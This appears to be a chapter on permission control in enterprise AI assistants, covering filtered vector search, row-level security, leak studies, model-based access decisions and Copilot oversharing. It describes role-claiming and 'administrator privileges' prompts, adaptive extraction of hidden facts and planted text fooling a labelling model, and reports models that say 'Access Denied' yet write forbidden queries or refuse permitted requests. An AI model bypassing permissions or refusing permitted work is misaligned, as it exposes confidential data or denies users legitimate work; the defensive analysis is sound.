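The layoffs plan has its own permissions, but an assistant usually searches passages rather than whole files. An indexing program cuts each document into passages of a few hundred words, often called chunks, and stores them in a search index. To keep the plan from Ben, the search needs a record of who may read the document each passage came from.

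Most assistants use vector search. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,500 numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When Ben asks "Which teams lose people in the spring?", the same model turns his question into a vector *q*. The search then ranks each passage *d* by its similarity to *q*, usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

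cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The application puts the top results, say ten, into the prompt. A passage from the plan will probably come first, because it answers the question best. The formula doesn't depend on who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls this the "relevance-authorization gap" and defines a secure search as one that returns only passages that are relevant enough and that the user is allowed to read.

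### Before, during or after the search

Engineers can apply the second condition by building separate indexes, by filtering during the search (pre-filtering) or by removing forbidden results afterwards (post-filtering).

With separate indexes, HR's passages are in one collection and engineering's in another, and the server searches only the collections Ben may use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this the strongest isolation, but storage and complexity grow with the number of boundaries. If HR and Finance share a budget file, the company must store it twice or create a third collection for files both can read. The server must also merge results when a user may search several collections. Separate indexes therefore suit a few large groups that share little, such as a software firm's customers.

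With pre-filtering, all passages are in one index, and each has a list of the users or groups that may read it. The server adds Ben's groups to the search as a condition, so the plan never becomes a candidate result. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking permissions at this stage and keeping the access decision outside the language model.

With post-filtering, the search ranks all documents, and the application then checks each result and drops those Ben isn't allowed to read. This works with any index and can use the company's live permission records. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes both kinds of filtering and calls post-filtering the most common.

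Post-filtering can leave very little. Suppose Ben may read 5% of the company's passages, and whether a passage is relevant has nothing to do with whether he may read it. Of ten results, he may read 0.5 on average. The chance that he may read none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The application can fetch more results than it needs:

| Results fetched | Readable on average | Chance that none is readable |
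| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 200 | 10 | Under 0.01% |

It takes 200 results, and up to 200 permission checks, to get ten readable passages on average.

In a real company, relevance and permission are related. Ben mostly asks about engineering and is allowed to read most engineering files, so post-filtering will often work better for him than the figures in the table. His question about the spring is an exception, because the best matches are all HR files. The application should then answer as if those files didn't exist, because a message such as "8 results hidden" would reveal to him that HR has written a good deal about teams losing people.

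The company could also leave the search unchanged and check only the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested such a check on documents that users could ask about but not quote. It removed any run of eight words that matched the source. No copied passages of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) remained, but an attacker who adapted three questions to the system's replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The check prevented copying, as it was designed to, but Ben doesn't need the plan's exact wording to learn which teams it names.

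### Row-level security

Row-level security moves the pre-filter into the database, so a programmer can't forget to add it to a search. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, and the database applies it to every query, including queries that contain no filter. In the database PostgreSQL, a policy for a table of passages could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE passages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

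CREATE POLICY readable ON passages FOR SELECT
  USING (reader_groups && current_setting('app.groups')::text[]);
```

Each row holds one passage, and `reader_groups` lists the groups that may read it. Before Ben's search, the server sets `app.groups` to his groups, for example `{engineering,all-staff}`. `&&` is true if the two lists share at least one group. Even if a programmer then asks for every row, the database returns only those Ben may read.

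The policy still depends on the server to supply the right groups. Many servers reuse database connections, so if Ana's groups remain set when Ben's request arrives on the same connection, his search runs with her permissions. Setting the groups for a single transaction prevents this. PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner from the policy. An assistant that connects as the owner would therefore search every document in the table, like the service account with too many rights in the previous section.

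### Permissions in Azure AI Search

Microsoft's search service, Azure AI Search, offers two ways to pre-filter. The older one, called a security filter, works by comparing strings:

1. The developer adds a field such as `group_ids` to the index and makes it filterable but not retrievable, so that search results don't show it.
2. When the application indexes the plan, it writes the HR group's ID into this field for every passage.
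3. When Ben asks a question, the server looks up his groups and adds a condition such as `group_ids/any(g: search.in(g, 'engineering, all-staff'))`.
4. The service returns only passages with at least one matching string.

The service doesn't check whether Ben belongs to these groups, or even whether they exist, so the filter depends on the server's code to list the right ones. If a bug makes the server send `hr` instead of `engineering`, the search returns the plan.

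In 2025 Microsoft introduced a native method as a preview, its term for features that it doesn't yet recommend for production use. The developer marks fields as lists of permitted users or groups and turns on permission filtering for the index. An indexer can copy these lists from sources such as Azure Data Lake Storage, or the application can supply them. With each of Ben's searches, the server sends his access token in a separate header along with its own credentials. The service verifies the token, identifies Ben and his groups, and builds the filter itself. A bug in the server's code can no longer make the filter treat Ben as a member of HR, but if the server sends Ana's token by mistake, Ben will still get her results.

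In the first preview version, each user or group field could hold at most 32 entries. If the company wanted 40 named people to read the plan, it had to create a group for them.

With both methods, the index holds a copy of each document's permissions. If HR removes a group from the plan's list of readers, the search keeps using the old list until somebody updates the index. A routine update that looks only for modified files can miss the change, because the plan's text has not changed. Microsoft's preview therefore includes a separate operation that copies permissions again. The company needs to decide how often to run it, which determines how long a person who has lost access may still find the file.

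### What counted as a leak

Three studies from 2026 compared searches with and without effective permission checks. They counted different events as leaks, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. Arceo and Narsing tested a search shared by several tenants, meaning customers or departments that use the same system but should see only their own data. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri simulated bugs in an application's filter. Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* tested systems that retrieve documents first and filter them afterwards. Its figures here come from the survey by Liu and colleagues.

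| Study | What counted as a leak | Without an effective early check | With one | Did it reach an answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arceo and Narsing | The search returned at least one passage from another tenant | 98–100% of probes | 0% | Not measured |
| Namboothiri | The search retrieved a forbidden passage | 86.1% of queries | 0% | Not necessarily |
| Namboothiri | An answer matched keywords from forbidden material | 41.3% and 29.5% | 0% | Yes |
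| Budigi and Sirigiri | A query returned another tenant's data | 0.2% of queries | 0% | No answers in the test |

Arceo and Narsing created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In 300 probes per configuration, a user asked for another tenant's material, for example a finance user looking for engineering documents. A search without permission checks returns what the user asks for, so a leak rate near 100% is unsurprising. The probes don't measure how often ordinary questions return forbidden passages. In a separate test with artificial vectors, where different tenants' passages were very similar, unfiltered search leaked in 52% of queries.

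The researchers also sent 90 prompts that tried to get around the system's restrictions, for example by claiming another role or asking for a debugging mode. Without the permission check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved another tenant's data. With it, none did, because the check depends on the user's groups, not the wording of the prompt.

The company should run the permission check on its own server. Arceo and Narsing got zero leaks even when the client, the program on the user's side, was responsible for calling the protected search, but a user who controls that program can call an unprotected search instead.

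How much a system appears to leak depends on which of Namboothiri's two kinds of leak is counted. If the search retrieves a forbidden passage, the application may still remove it before writing the prompt. But other components, such as a model that reorders the results, may process the passage first, and the application may store it in a log. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises Namboothiri's conclusion as requiring permission checks before any learned component runs. Keyword matches in the answer are closer to what the company fears, since Ben would read the answer. But as a measure of leaks, keyword matching has the same weaknesses as a word list.

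Budigi and Sirigiri's result is the weakest evidence of the three. The 0.2% rate is two leaks in 1,000 queries, and it depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate. If the protected system had the same true rate, it would have a 13.5% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries. The better argument for their design is that the database applies the filter before it returns anything.

Budigi and Sirigiri, like Liu and colleagues, credit row-level security for the drop to zero. But the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print is an ordinary search with the tenant and the permitted users in its `WHERE` clause. The application has to write that clause, and a programmer can forget it as easily as a separate filter. Only a policy attached to the table, as in the PostgreSQL example, protects against this omission.

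Liu and colleagues conclude from such results that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking them early. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also calls post-filtering "insufficient alone". Yet Arceo and Narsing also measured post-filtering on its own and found no leaks at any collection size. A correct post-filter keeps forbidden passages out of the prompt, but a single mistake in it can expose everything the search has already fetched.

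Results in the wider literature are also more optimistic than they should be. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers published up to July 2026, and 32 annotators classified them by what each had measured. Of the 26 that mainly measured whether a system blocked access to documents or answers, 96% reported an improvement. The annotators had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of the 118 papers, mostly because researchers had tested their own defences. Only 11 of all the papers surveyed tested an attacker who could adapt several questions to the system's replies. This gap is serious for defences that judge text but smaller for permission filters, which don't read the question.

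### The cost in speed and missed results

Checking permissions takes little time. In Arceo and Narsing's system, it added about 19 milliseconds to a search, about 14 of which were spent verifying the user's identity with another server. The language model then took three to seven seconds to answer through a commercial API.

The larger problem with post-filtering is lower recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds. Arceo and Narsing measured recall in a post-filtering system that fetched five times as many results as it needed. With 100 passages in the collection, the top five results included all the relevant ones. Recall fell to 10% with 1,000 passages and to 0.2% with 50,000, though the user still saw nothing forbidden.

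This drop is much steeper than in the example with 5% access. If Ben's share of the passages stayed at 5%, a larger collection wouldn't reduce the number of results he can read. In the test, the tenant's documents probably make up a shrinking share of a growing collection, which is a realistic problem for a small customer on a large shared system.

Pre-filtering avoids the problem if the search compares the question with every permitted passage. If a user has access to 5% of a million passages, the search makes 50,000 comparisons instead of a million, so filtering also makes it faster. Filtering can also improve the results. In Arceo and Narsing's test with artificial vectors, it raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' passages no longer took up places.

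Large systems usually search an approximate index instead of comparing the question with every passage. The index is often a graph that links each passage to others with similar vectors. The search starts somewhere in the graph and keeps moving to passages closer to the question. It visits only a small part of the collection, but it occasionally misses a good match.

A permission filter can break this method. Suppose each passage has 16 links and Ben may read a random 5% of passages. On average, fewer than one of the 16 links leads to a passage he may read, and 44% of passages have no such link. If the search moves only through permitted passages, it soon gets stuck. If it moves through all passages but keeps only the permitted ones, it has to visit about 20 times as many to collect the same number of results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* describes this as a known trade-off, in which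 filters break the assumptions that approximate indexes rely on for recall.

A filter inside the database can still lose permitted results in the same way as post-filtering. Budigi and Sirigiri used version 0.6.0 of pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. With an approximate index, that version first collects a fixed number of candidates, 40 by default, and then applies the filter. With 20 tenants of equal size, about two of the 40 candidates would belong to the right tenant, fewer than the five requested. The search is still as secure as with pre-filtering, because forbidden rows never leave the database.

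Budigi and Sirigiri report that searching by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds in their single database and 1.77 milliseconds in a simulated system with separate tables. They measured speed but not recall, so the comparison doesn't show whether both systems found the same passages. Newer versions of pgvector can continue a search until it finds enough permitted results. A company should test any such system with the accounts of people who have permission to read very few documents, because an administrator's searches will look fine even when those users get too few results.

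Access-aware indexes deal with the problem by using permissions when the index is built. One design divides the passages by who may read them. Suppose 40,000 passages are open to engineers only and 10,000 to all staff. Ben's search covers only those two parts and skips the other 950,000 passages. He may read everything in both parts, so the approximate search works normally within each.

The number of parts can become a problem, since even ten groups allow 1,023 combinations that could share a file. Engineers can merge rare combinations and filter within the merged parts, or store some passages twice, trading memory for speed. Another design keeps one graph but adds links between passages with the same readers, so a filtered search is less likely to get stuck. In both designs, changing a document's permissions may mean moving its passages or rebuilding links, so they suit companies whose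 permissions change slowly.

### Old permissions, shared caches and combined facts

A permission filter can apply its rule correctly to permissions that are out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a policy change can affect every passage. If HR closes a folder of 2,000 files to one group, and each file has 30 passages, the indexing program must update 60,000 entries. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a delay of about 3.5 milliseconds between updating a document's details in one table and updating its vector in another table of the same database. If a company copies permissions from its file store every night, the delay could be up to 24 hours.

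A second check can close most of this gap. The search filters by the copied permissions, and the application then checks the ten results against the live records before it writes the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines these two filters in its insurance office example and adds a separate index for the most restricted files. The second check removes passages if HR has withdrawn access to them since the last update. It can't add passages that HR has just granted access to, because the search never returns them, so Ana may have to wait for a new file to appear.

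Deleting a file raises a similar problem, because some vector indexes only mark the entry as removed and keep its vector until the next rebuild. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chakraborttii and colleagues used software to partly reconstruct text from such leftover vectors. Ben couldn't do this through the chat window, but someone with access to the index's files might be able to.

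Records can also be wrong from the start, for example when somebody tags the plan as a newsletter. Some assistants search by vector and then follow links from the results to related documents, which gives a wrong label more chances to do damage. According to Liu and colleagues, defences for such systems remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. The role filter ARBITER replaces the labels with a model's judgement, but the model also makes errors. And if HR has shared the folder too widely (oversharing), the labels can match its permissions exactly and still give too many people access.

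To save time and money, an application may store the answer to a common question and reuse it without searching again. Suppose Ana asks which teams lose people in the spring, and the assistant answers from the plan. If Ben asks the same question an hour later, and the cache matches questions without checking who is asking, he gets Ana's answer and no permission filter runs. Arceo and Narsing list cached tool results and stored conversations among the ways data can cross between tenants. They recommend storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking permissions again at every turn.

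The rule for fine-tuned models, that a user must be allowed to read every source, also works for cached answers. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, which deals with what agents remember between conversations, states it for an item *d* that an application derives from a set of sources *S*:

Aud(*d*) = ⋂ Aud(*s*), for all *s* in *S*

Under this rule, only HR can see an answer based on the plan and the staff handbook, even if most of the text comes from the handbook. To apply it, the application must save the list of sources with each answer. The rule is strict, since even a harmless sentence about holiday dates becomes HR-only if the plan was among the sources, but following it requires no judgement about the text.

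The same rule doesn't help when Ben may read every source. Suppose he has access to a seating plan showing 12 fewer desks for the support team from April, a list of cancelled training courses and a budget with a new line for severance pay. None of them mentions layoffs. If he asks the assistant what is changing in the spring, it could find all three in seconds and infer what HR is planning. Each call to allow(Ben, document, read) correctly returns yes, but the function checks one document at a time and can't account for what they reveal together. Ben could have made the connection without the assistant, but he would have had to know which three files to open. If somebody notices the connection before he does, HR could restrict the budget line or the seating plan until it announces the layoffs.

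## Asking a model to decide who may see what

A person who read the seating plan, the list of cancelled courses and the budget together might notice what they reveal. That is one reason to consider using a language model to help decide permissions, since it can read both the documents and the company's policy about them.

Companies also write many of their policies in ordinary language. HR might write, "Staffing plans are for HR only until the announcement, and after that managers may read the parts about their own teams." Somebody has to turn this into groups, attributes and dates before ordinary code can enforce it. *LLMAC* (2026) argues that a language model could act as a single decision layer that combines roles, attributes and owners' access lists, so administrators wouldn't have to choose one of them, and that the model could explain each decision.

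Many documents have no useful label. A company with ten years of files probably never labeled most of them, and some of the labels it has will be wrong. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) object in *ARBITER* that the exact classifications that role-based filters rely on are costly to update and still imperfect.

A model could decide access passage by passage, which would help when one document holds passages of different sensitivity. A quarterly HR report, for example, might open with headcounts that anyone may know and end with notes on three employees' illnesses. The function allow(*user*, *document*, *action*) gives one answer for the whole file, so HR must either withhold the headcounts from other staff or show them the medical notes.

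### A permission test based on a game

ARBITER is a document assistant that uses a language model to enforce roles. Administrators describe each role in a few sentences of plain English. The model decides which roles could plausibly ask a given question, and the system continues only if the user's role is among them. The system then adds the role to the question, searches the documents, writes an answer and checks it against the retrieved text. Finally, the model judges whether the answer suits the user's role.

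In the company's case, the model would have to predict who might ask "Which teams lose people in the spring?" Both a head of engineering and Ben might well ask that, but someone who would plausibly ask a question may not have HR's permission to see the answer.

Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER on Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game in which each class of character, such as wizard or cleric, can cast certain spells. The document store held 603 spell descriptions, each tagged with the classes that can use the spell. A user's class served as the role, so a wizard could read about Fireball but not Cure Wounds. Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128.

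The researchers compared ARBITER with a static filter, which passes on a document only if the user's class exactly matches one of the document's tags. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the four open models they tried. The last two rows follow from the published precision and recall, and the last column shows how a program that blocked every question would score.

| | ARBITER | Static filter | Block everything |
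| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% | 67% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Forbidden questions let through, of 261 | about 23 | about 5 | 0 |
| Permitted questions blocked, of 128 | about 35 | about 32 | 128 |

The F1 scores look close, and Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that such systems are approaching the maturity companies need. But ARBITER let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the static filter. Its miss rate was about 9%, and a curious user can rephrase. If each new wording had an independent 9% chance of getting through, Ben would have a better than even chance of success after eight attempts. (In practice, his attempts wouldn't be independent, so it might take him more or fewer.)

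The static filter's own errors came mostly from the search and the model that wrote the answers, not from permissions. The search discarded any document whose similarity to the question was below 0.5, so some users got nothing even though they had permission. The model had also learned about the game in training, so when a paladin asked about Conjure Animals, a spell that paladins can't cast, it explained the spell even though the filter supplied no description. An off-the-shelf model couldn't do this with the layoffs plan, because the plan wasn't in its training data.

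The choice of game therefore made the static filter look worse than it would in an office. It probably also made ARBITER look better, since a model can learn from the internet roughly which classes cast which spells, but not who may see a particular company's HR files. Every spell had a tag, so the test doesn't cover unlabelled documents, where a model would be most useful.

The researchers chose a game because real company data is confidential. They acknowledge that the game lacks complications such as temporary permissions and inherited roles, and that they didn't measure delay, although each question goes through several model calls. They say the remaining gap may be unacceptable where access control has to be absolute.

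### Questions to a database

Companies keep much of their information in databases rather than files. A text-to-SQL system lets employees ask about it in ordinary language and translates each question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. In a database, permissions can apply to single columns. This PostgreSQL statement lets analysts list employees' names and departments but not their salaries:

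```
GRANT SELECT (name, department) ON employees TO analyst;
```

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) added policies of this kind to two public collections of database questions, Spider and the more complex BIRD. Each database has four roles, with access ranging from the full database to a few harmless columns, which produced about 55,000 question-role pairs. The system should refuse a question if answering it requires a table or column that the role can't read.

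The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single prompt contains the question, the database structure and the policy, and the model either writes a query or refuses. In the second, one model writes a query without seeing the policy, and another model checks the query against the policy. For the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples of correct queries and correct refusals. The table gives precision and recall for refusals, so high recall means that few forbidden questions got through.

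| Design | Spider: precision | Recall | F1 | BIRD: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini writes, GPT-4o mini checks | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, one prompt | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B writes, GPT-4o mini checks | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
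| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Separating the two jobs helped GPT-4o mini on both collections. Mistral's larger gain comes mostly from having a better model do the checking. When Mistral checked its own queries on Spider, it refused 96% of the forbidden questions, but half of its refusals were wrong. Its F1 was 0.66, about the same as the 0.67 that a system refusing everything would score if half the questions were forbidden.

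Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, but that result didn't carry over to BIRD, whose databases the model hadn't trained on. Smaller models such as Mistral sometimes began a reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

None of these cases needed a model's judgement about permissions. Klisura and colleagues produced the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared the columns used in each question's correct query, which the collections supply, with the columns the role may read. A company has no correct query for a new question, but code can run the same check on the query that the first model has just written. PostgreSQL already does this when it enforces its `GRANT` statements on every query it receives. The second model in the pipeline repeats the database's work and makes mistakes that the database wouldn't make.

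### Longer policies and combined permissions

The case for using models is strongest for long, complicated policies, but models also made more errors on them. Klisura and colleagues divided BIRD's policies into short ones of about 2,700 characters, medium ones of 8,000 and long ones of 22,700. The two-model design's F1 fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones, and the single prompt's fell from 0.81 to 0.63.

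With long policies, the two GPT-4o mini models still refused 97% of forbidden questions, but only 53% of their refusals were right, so most of their errors were refusals of people who had permission. (The paper also gives this design a leakage rate of 33% on long policies, which is hard to reconcile with 97% recall.) The fine-tuned Mistral model made the more dangerous error of answering forbidden questions. The share it refused fell from 90% to about 48%, so it answered more than half of them. Database software, by contrast, applies a long list of `GRANT` statements as reliably as a short one.

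OrgAccess, a benchmark of invented workplace requests, tests models on policies that are less like database code. It uses 40 kinds of permission, such as spending limits and country restrictions, and the model must grant full access, grant partial access or reject the request. Easy cases involve one permission, medium cases three and hard cases five. On the hard cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.28 for each of the three answers.

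Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on the same benchmark. Its average F1 over the three answers was 0.29 on easy cases and 0.20 on hard ones. Adding a second model to check the first raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.25. On medium and hard cases, the single model never correctly granted full access.

Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three answers were equally common. When strong models score lower than that, there is some reason to suspect the answer key too. A language model wrote most of the OrgAccess cases and their answers, and although experts reviewed the hard ones, some of the remaining answers may be debatable. That would also be a problem for model-based permissions, because if people can't agree on what five overlapping permissions allow, the company needs to clarify its policy before a person or a model can apply it.

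### Results for newer models

Nearly all the models in these tests came out before mid-2025 and are now old. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a harder collection that includes requests to change data. They had a language model invent plausible roles for 53 databases, and four people with database expertise reviewed the roles. The first figure in each cell is the share of all requests that ended in a violation, and the second is the share that the model refused even though the user had permission.

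| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning variant | 2.1% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder variant | 33.6% / 0.6% | 49.9% / 0.1% | 45.2% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |
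| GPT-4o mini | 17.0% / 10.4% | 29.7% / 5.1% | 25.4% / 12.2% |

GPT-5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4o mini. Reasoning before answering also seems to help a great deal, judging by the two DeepSeek variants. Klisura and colleagues found a smaller effect. When they stopped asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, the two-model design's F1 score on Spider fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

Still, about 65% of the BIRD requests were forbidden, so GPT-5's 10.5% means it mishandled up to one in six of the forbidden ones. Violations became more common as questions required combining more tables.

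Some violations in this test don't leak data. GPT-5 mini committed about 194 violations in 1,534 BIRD requests. In about 126 of those violations, its query used only permitted columns. The model should have refused but answered a slightly different question. A database would run such a query and return a misleading answer without revealing a forbidden column. Only about 4.5% of requests led the model to try to use columns that the user wasn't allowed to read.

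Fei and Yang also tried some common remedies. Leaving forbidden columns out of the database description reduced violations for several weaker models, but GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It guessed the names of hidden columns more often, and more often answered a different question using the columns listed. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B cut violations on Spider from 36.9% to 4.3%, but needless refusals rose from 0.5% to 19.9% of all requests, or more than a third of the permitted ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved one model's results and worsened another's.

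The tests don't cover facts that a user could infer from permitted data. Fei and Yang give the example of working out a salary range from hourly wages and hours worked, but leave such inferences for future work. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would connect the seating plan, the cancelled courses and the budget line.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and both have newer successors. SudoBench is still the best evidence on models from 2026, and in it models got only about half the pairs right even when the prompt listed the user's permissions. Today's best models probably do better on all these tests, but even a 1% miss rate would be high for a decision that needs only a lookup.

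### Permissions inside the model

Some researchers build permissions into the model instead of describing them in a prompt. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) do this for models fine-tuned on confidential files. They reject methods that only make leaks unlikely, because in their view "you either achieve access control or not". They group files with the same permitted readers into domains. As in *SEQR*, each domain has its own adapter, and the system activates only the adapters that match the user's permissions.

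This works well for a user with access to one domain. For users with access to several, such as HR and Finance, the researchers first tried running several adapters together and averaging their effects, but performance dropped sharply with more than two domains. Merging the adapters in advance worked better, though quality still fell as the number of domains grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains gave the best answers. It also takes the most computing, because many adapters must be trained on the same files and *n* domains allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The researchers expect real companies to need far fewer.

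They also propose an audit. The auditor asks the same question about HR files twice, once as Ana and once as a user with no domains in common with her, and measures how much better Ana's answer is. A large average difference over many questions shows that the separation works, but an average can hide a single leaked fact.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities by dividing up the model's parameters. Adapters avoid part of this problem if the base model was never trained on the confidential files.

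*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mixed document, where the prompt already contains both permitted and forbidden details. Its method changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The researchers recorded how the lists changed when they added a statement of the user's permissions to the prompt, and found that 17 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. This suggests that a small adjustment can control how the model responds to permissions.

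PERMIT first reduces a hidden state *h* to a much shorter list, *z* = *Rh*, where *R* is a matrix learned in training. It then adjusts *z* for the user's permission level *k* and adds the change back to *h*:

*h′* = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*W*ₖ*z* + *b*ₖ − *z*)

The matrix *W*ₖ and the list *b*ₖ are learned separately for each permission level, and *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. Results were best at about *α* = 0.5. Stronger adjustments also suppressed information the user was allowed to see.

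Sun and colleagues tested the method on hospital documents with four roles, each with four permission levels. Leakage is the share of answers that revealed information beyond the user's permission level, and F1 measures how well the answers gave the permitted facts. ControlNet is an earlier method that also acts on hidden states.

| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | F1 |
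| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

PERMIT leaked much less than a prompt containing the same rules, and its answers were about as useful or better. Adding instructions such as "Pretend you have administrator privileges" raised PERMIT's leakage on Llama to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for the prompt. Both models tested are small and date from 2024, so the prompt might do better with a current model.

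The permission levels in this test are lists of fields, such as a patient's address or telephone number. If a hospital stores these fields separately, code can delete the forbidden ones before the record enters the prompt, so the model can't repeat them. PERMIT is more useful for free text, where sensitive details aren't stored in separate fields. But API customers could use it only if their provider offered it.

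In both methods, software other than the model identifies the user and supplies the permissions. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as strengthening existing access control, not replacing it.

### Labels from a model, access from a rule

A model can help with unlabelled and mixed documents without deciding who gets access. When the company indexes its files, before Ben asks anything, the model can read each passage and propose a label, such as "staffing plan" or "health information". Someone in HR reviews doubtful labels, the index stores the final ones, and an ordinary rule decides which groups may read passages with each label. Ben can then find the headcounts in the quarterly report but not the notes on illnesses.

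The model may make just as many errors this way, but they are easier to deal with. Ben can't change a stored label by rephrasing his question. HR can review the labels before anyone searches, and correcting one fixes it for every later question. However, a document's author could plant text in it that leads the model to give it a harmless label.

A model's label should be able to restrict access without human approval, but not widen it. If the model overlooks a sensitive passage, the document's existing permissions still apply, so nobody gains access. If it mislabels a layoff plan as a newsletter, the plan stays restricted until someone in HR approves wider access.

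A model can also restrict too much. Suppose the index has 20,000 passages that everyone can read, and 200 of them contain personal details that only HR should see. With error rates like ARBITER's, which come from a different task and are only illustrative here, the model would find 182 of the 200 but also flag about 5,400 harmless passages, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. HR couldn't review them all quickly, and hiding them all would make the assistant much less useful. The company would need a more precise model, or it could start with the folders most likely to contain personal details.

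Telling a model about the user's permissions can be useful even when a rule enforces them. In Fei and Yang's example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The analyst may read the sales table but not employees' departments, so the database rejects the obvious query and returns an error. A model given the permissions could explain what is missing, or offer a breakdown that needs only the sales table. If the model misreads the permissions and writes the forbidden query anyway, the database will still reject the query.

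## How document rules fail in deployed assistants

A database can reject a forbidden query only if its permissions are correct and the query goes through it. Both conditions can fail in a company with thousands of folders and several ways to search them. The record of who is allowed to read a file may be wrong, or the file may lack the label that a rule depends on. The software may also fail to apply the rule, or apply it to some ways of reaching the file but not others.

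There are public examples of all these failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, chats and files. Many of the files are in SharePoint or in OneDrive, where employees keep their own documents. Microsoft says every prompt runs with the permissions of the user who wrote it, so Copilot avoids the problem of the all-powerful service account, but Ben's own account may be able to open more than HR realises.

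### Files that too many people can open

In a comedy sketch posted on TikTok in December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Security researchers say they already see real cases like this, according to the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, told Fortune of "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who shouldn't have had it.

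Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no numbers, so his statement is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Fortune also cites Microsoft's figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with simple tools, but that figure includes companies that might be exposed and haven't leaked anything. In its guidance for customers, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. This is better evidence, because Microsoft sells Copilot and has little reason to exaggerate its risks.

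Oversharing means more people can open a file than anyone intended. An employee may have shared a site with the whole company or created a public link, or a group may have kept access that nobody has reviewed in years. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because somebody added a project group three years ago. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, it summarises the board papers.

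The same thing could happen to the layoffs plan. Suppose a manager couldn't open a holiday calendar in the Staffing folder, so somebody in HR shared the whole folder with "Everyone except external users", a group built into SharePoint. A year later, Ana saves the plan there, so allow(Ben, plan, read) returns yes. A search that correctly filters by permissions will then show Ben the plan.

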